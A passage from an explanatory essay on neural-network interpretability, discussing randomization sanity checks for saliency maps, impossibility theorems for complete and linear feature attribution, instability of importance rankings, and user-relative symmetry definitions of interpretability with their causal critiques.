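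| Method | Constant shift (the map should stay the same) | Random weights (the map should change) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same | Changed |
| Guided Backprop | Same | Hardly changed |
| Gradient times input | Changed | Signs scrambled, outline still visible |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same | Signs scrambled, outline still visible |

Guided Backprop passes the invariance test but fails the sensitivity test. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which concludes that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image. Its maps look very similar to an edge detector's.

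The outline remains visible in the last two rows because both methods multiply by the pixel values. If we multiply a white digit on a black background by random numbers, the background stays at zero and the digit remains recognizable. But the signs of the attributions did change. The rank correlation between the original and new attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed much higher when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, so people who look only at the brightness of a heat map could miss the change.

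In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess the labels of new pictures. The gradient maps changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit, which an observer could easily accept as a sensible explanation.

### How much the randomization tests show

Later work found that the results depend on the pictures. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to its edges. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that combined two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient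 both passed this version of the test. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), DeepLIFT and every method that backpropagates gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. One of the similarity measures, SSIM, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch and includes the factor

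$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C} ,$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of about zero, so SSIM rates them as very different. A method that returned pure noise would thus appear to be extremely sensitive to the weights. However, it would also return a new map when nothing had changed, so it would fail even the weakest test of invariance. Sensitivity tests catch methods that always give the same answer, and invariance tests catch methods that give a random one.

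Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no choice of upper layers can make the output depend on it. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, then by their theorem the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights. In ResNet-34, where skip connections carry signals past each block of layers, randomizing one layer left the outputs clearly correlated with the originals.

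They accept the principle behind the test but recommend using it only to check whether an explanation responds to the weights at all. This check is enough to reject a method that never responds, but it does not show that the method with the largest response is the most faithful.

The same control is useful for explanations of hidden activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, common quality scores, including one for how well short descriptions match the features, were similar to those for trained models. A high description score therefore does not show that the features come from anything the model learned.

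### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

A method's output can depend on the model and still not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near one input, for example whether earning slightly more would raise a credit score. They study methods that satisfy completeness and are "linear", meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

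Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 dollars, the baseline income is zero, and income contributes separately to the score. Each model below joins the listed points with straight lines, and the last line continues beyond 50,000.

| Model | Points at 0 | Points at 40,000 | Points at 50,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Raises the score |
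| B | 0 | 8 | 5 | 5 | Lowers the score |
| C | 7 | 4 | 5 | −2 | Raises the score |

A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. A and C respond in the same way near the applicant's income but have attributions with opposite signs. Every complete and linear method gives these attributions, because its attribution can only be the difference between the points at 50,000 and at 0.

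The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose the user has a test, based only on a feature's attributions, for deciding which of two behaviours a model has near the input. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest among models with the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

A coin flip already achieves a total of 1. The proof requires baselines that extend beyond the neighbourhood the user cares about, and a set of possible models that can vary freely outside that neighbourhood, as large enough ReLU networks can.

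The theorem does not show that the attributions are wrong, since in both A and B the applicant's income does add 5 points compared with no income. The mistake is to use that comparison to advise the applicant about earning a little more. That is a *local* question, so it needs a local method such as the gradient, which does distinguish A from B. For any model with a gradient, the gradient describes the model well in a small enough neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues state this result with a single neighbourhood for all models, which is too strong, because a model can be flat at 50,000 dollars and rise steeply one dollar later.

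Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered averages over models. Their example is the model $ax^2 - x$ at the input $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for about 31% of models. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that this rate is between a quarter and a half whenever the baseline's average square is between 0.5 and 1. A single baseline of 0.8 meets that condition, since its square is 0.64, but gives a rate of only about 2%. The claim therefore needs a further condition, such as an average baseline of zero.

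They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanation methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and detect if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

Part of this failure probably comes from how the experiments interpreted the attributions. In the first task, a larger attribution counted as evidence that raising the feature would help. Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 points per thousand dollars of income, the baseline is the average income of 50,000 dollars, and an applicant earns 30,000. The attribution is −2, although earning more would help. Dividing it by the applicant's difference from the baseline, −20 thousand dollars, would recover the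 correct slope. This sign problem may be why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since no input can then lie below it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and querying the model directly. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than its input, and we want to find a bump of height 0.01 in the middle of an interval of width 0.05. The bump must be at least 0.02 wide, so a random query has a 40% chance of hitting it, and five queries find it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

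### When the set of transformations is too large

Requiring more invariance can make faithfulness impossible. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that a ranking of features by overall importance can't always be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and free of ties. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, so that one training run produces a credit model that relies more on income and another produces a model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income above the ratio for the first model and below it for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it can't be faithful to both unless ties are allowed.

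The proof is only four lines long, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their solution is to average SHAP values over at least 25 models and report ties between interchangeable features. The average describes what models trained on this data tend to use, not the particular model that refused an applicant. (They also describe Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is incorrect, since integrated gradients has both properties.)

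### Symmetries that depend on the user

Someone has to choose the transformations, because requiring invariance under too few lets the explanation depend on notation, and requiring it under too many makes the explanation impossible or empty. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* leaves much of this choice to the person who will use the model. It defines a model as interpretable for a given user if the model has four properties, which the paper calls symmetries.

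| Symmetry | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can predict the model's outputs | Reasoning from a translated input gives the same answer as translating the model's output |
| Information invariance | A much smaller description of the input keeps everything relevant to the output | One pixel's exact brightness doesn't matter for telling cats from dogs |
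| Concept-closure invariance | Translated terms still apply to the same objects | "Black" can become the French "noir" but not "un" |
| Structural invariance | The model has a form the user can reason about | A user who thinks only in linear terms needs a linear model |

The second property makes the first one easier to check. There are about $10^{30}$ possible 10-by-10 pictures made of black or white pixels, far too many to test, whereas a short list of concepts may have only a few hundred combinations. The paper rejects ordinary feature attribution because attribution works with the original inputs and does not guarantee that a smaller description exists.

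The fourth property depends most clearly on the user. A student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot reproduce a model that gives a high probability when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but a researcher who also uses functions with a bend can. The model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student. The paper takes each user's set of mental models as given, so someone would have to find out what that set contains before applying the definition.

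*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, makes the dependence on the user more explicit. It begins with premises about a "target entity", which can be an expert, a group or another AI system. Different premises lead to different theories of interpretability, much as different postulates lead to geometries other than Euclid's. For users with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, it derives three symmetries. The model must use concepts as the user does, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the user can follow.

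Barbiero and colleagues in effect choose a scale type for concepts. If a user says that enlarging an apple increases its size, then enlarging it must also increase the model's score for "size", but in their account the amount of the increase is a convention. In Stevens's terms, the score is on an ordinal scale, so it is meaningless to say that one apple's size score is twice as high as another's.

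### The causal objection

*The Standard Interpretable Model* turns each symmetry into a quantity that researchers can measure and reduce during training. This partly answers the objection in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) that the four-symmetry framework does not link broken symmetries to concrete failures. But measuring a violation doesn't show what goes wrong because of it, whereas the example of the cat in the shifted digits did.

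Their other objection is that a network may rely on a pattern that has no name in the user's vocabulary. They compare the preference for human-friendly symmetries to the streetlight effect, in which someone looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Researchers who look only for structure that fits the vocabulary may miss such a pattern even when it changes the network's behaviour.

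This matters most for networks that already exist. The user-relative definitions can help an engineer build a model that a doctor can follow, but they can also imply that a given network is uninterpretable for that doctor. An explanation that omitted a model's nonlinearity because a student couldn't follow it would still be unfaithful, since the student's difficulty doesn't make the nonlinearity a matter of notation.

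### What could play the part of the balance?

In the theory of weight, how objects behave on a balance determines which scales are admissible, but somebody has to choose the balance first. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

For a network, a set of experiments takes the place of the balance. If the experiments only set inputs and record outputs, the two carpet networks are equivalent, and any change of weights that preserves the function is only a change of notation. If the experiments also include deleting hidden units, the carpet networks are no longer equivalent. Rescaling a ReLU unit is still only a change of notation, because a deleted unit contributes nothing whether or not it was rescaled. On this account, the user chooses which experiments matter, and the network's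 responses determine which transformations are admissible.

An intervention, like a baseline, has to be converted along with the notation. Suppose an engineer adds 1 to a unit's activation and then rewrites the network so that this activation is ten times as large. To make the same intervention, the engineer now has to add 10. Similarly, if the engineer rotates the residual stream, "delete the third entry" refers to a different direction, so the engineer has to specify the original direction in the new axes.

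Joshi and colleagues propose something similar to scale types for hidden activations, in which the task determines how much the activations can be transformed without harm. For separating two classes with a linear rule, any reversible linear change of axes is harmless, with or without a shift. Steering a model's behaviour may require keeping groups of related concepts apart, although the axes within a group can mix. Editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual concepts, but their order and scale don't matter. They leave open how much freedom each task allows in practice.

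### Evidence that would decide

If engineers correctly convert an intervention from one notation to another, its effect stays the same, so a method that predicts a different effect in each notation must be wrong at least once. This follows without an experiment, but experiments are needed to measure how large such errors are and to find out whether invariant methods also predict better within a single notation.

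The occlusion tests by Binder and colleagues give some evidence on the second point. They replaced patches of photographs with blurred copies and compared the effects on the network's output with the attributions. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP matched these effects substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The gradient passes the constant-shift test and LRP fails it, so invariance was not associated with better predictions here. This is unsurprising, because the test used one encoding throughout, so a lack of invariance does not lower a method's score, and blurring a patch is a much larger change than the gradient describes. Replacing the patches with something other than blurred copies could also change the result.

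A better experiment would write the same networks in several equivalent ways, fix a list of interventions in advance, and test how well each method predicts their effects in every version. The comparison should include the equal-division rule, an edge detector and a network with random weights, to show how well a method can score without using anything the model learned. It should also include direct queries that use the same amount of computation. If the queries predict the effects better than attributions do, there is little reason to use attributions for that task.

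For explanations of mechanisms, the interventions would have to be inside the network. Joshi and colleagues warn that if replacing a group of activations changes the output, this shows only that the group is sufficient to change it on the tested inputs, not that the group is necessary, because other parts of the network may do the same job. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found about half could be read as claiming more than the experiments established.

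The streetlight objection needs its own test. Researchers could train a network on pictures in which a faint texture that the user has no word for determines the correct label. After confirming that removing the texture changes the output, they could check whether explanations built from the user's concepts reveal that something is missing or attribute the decision to visible shapes.
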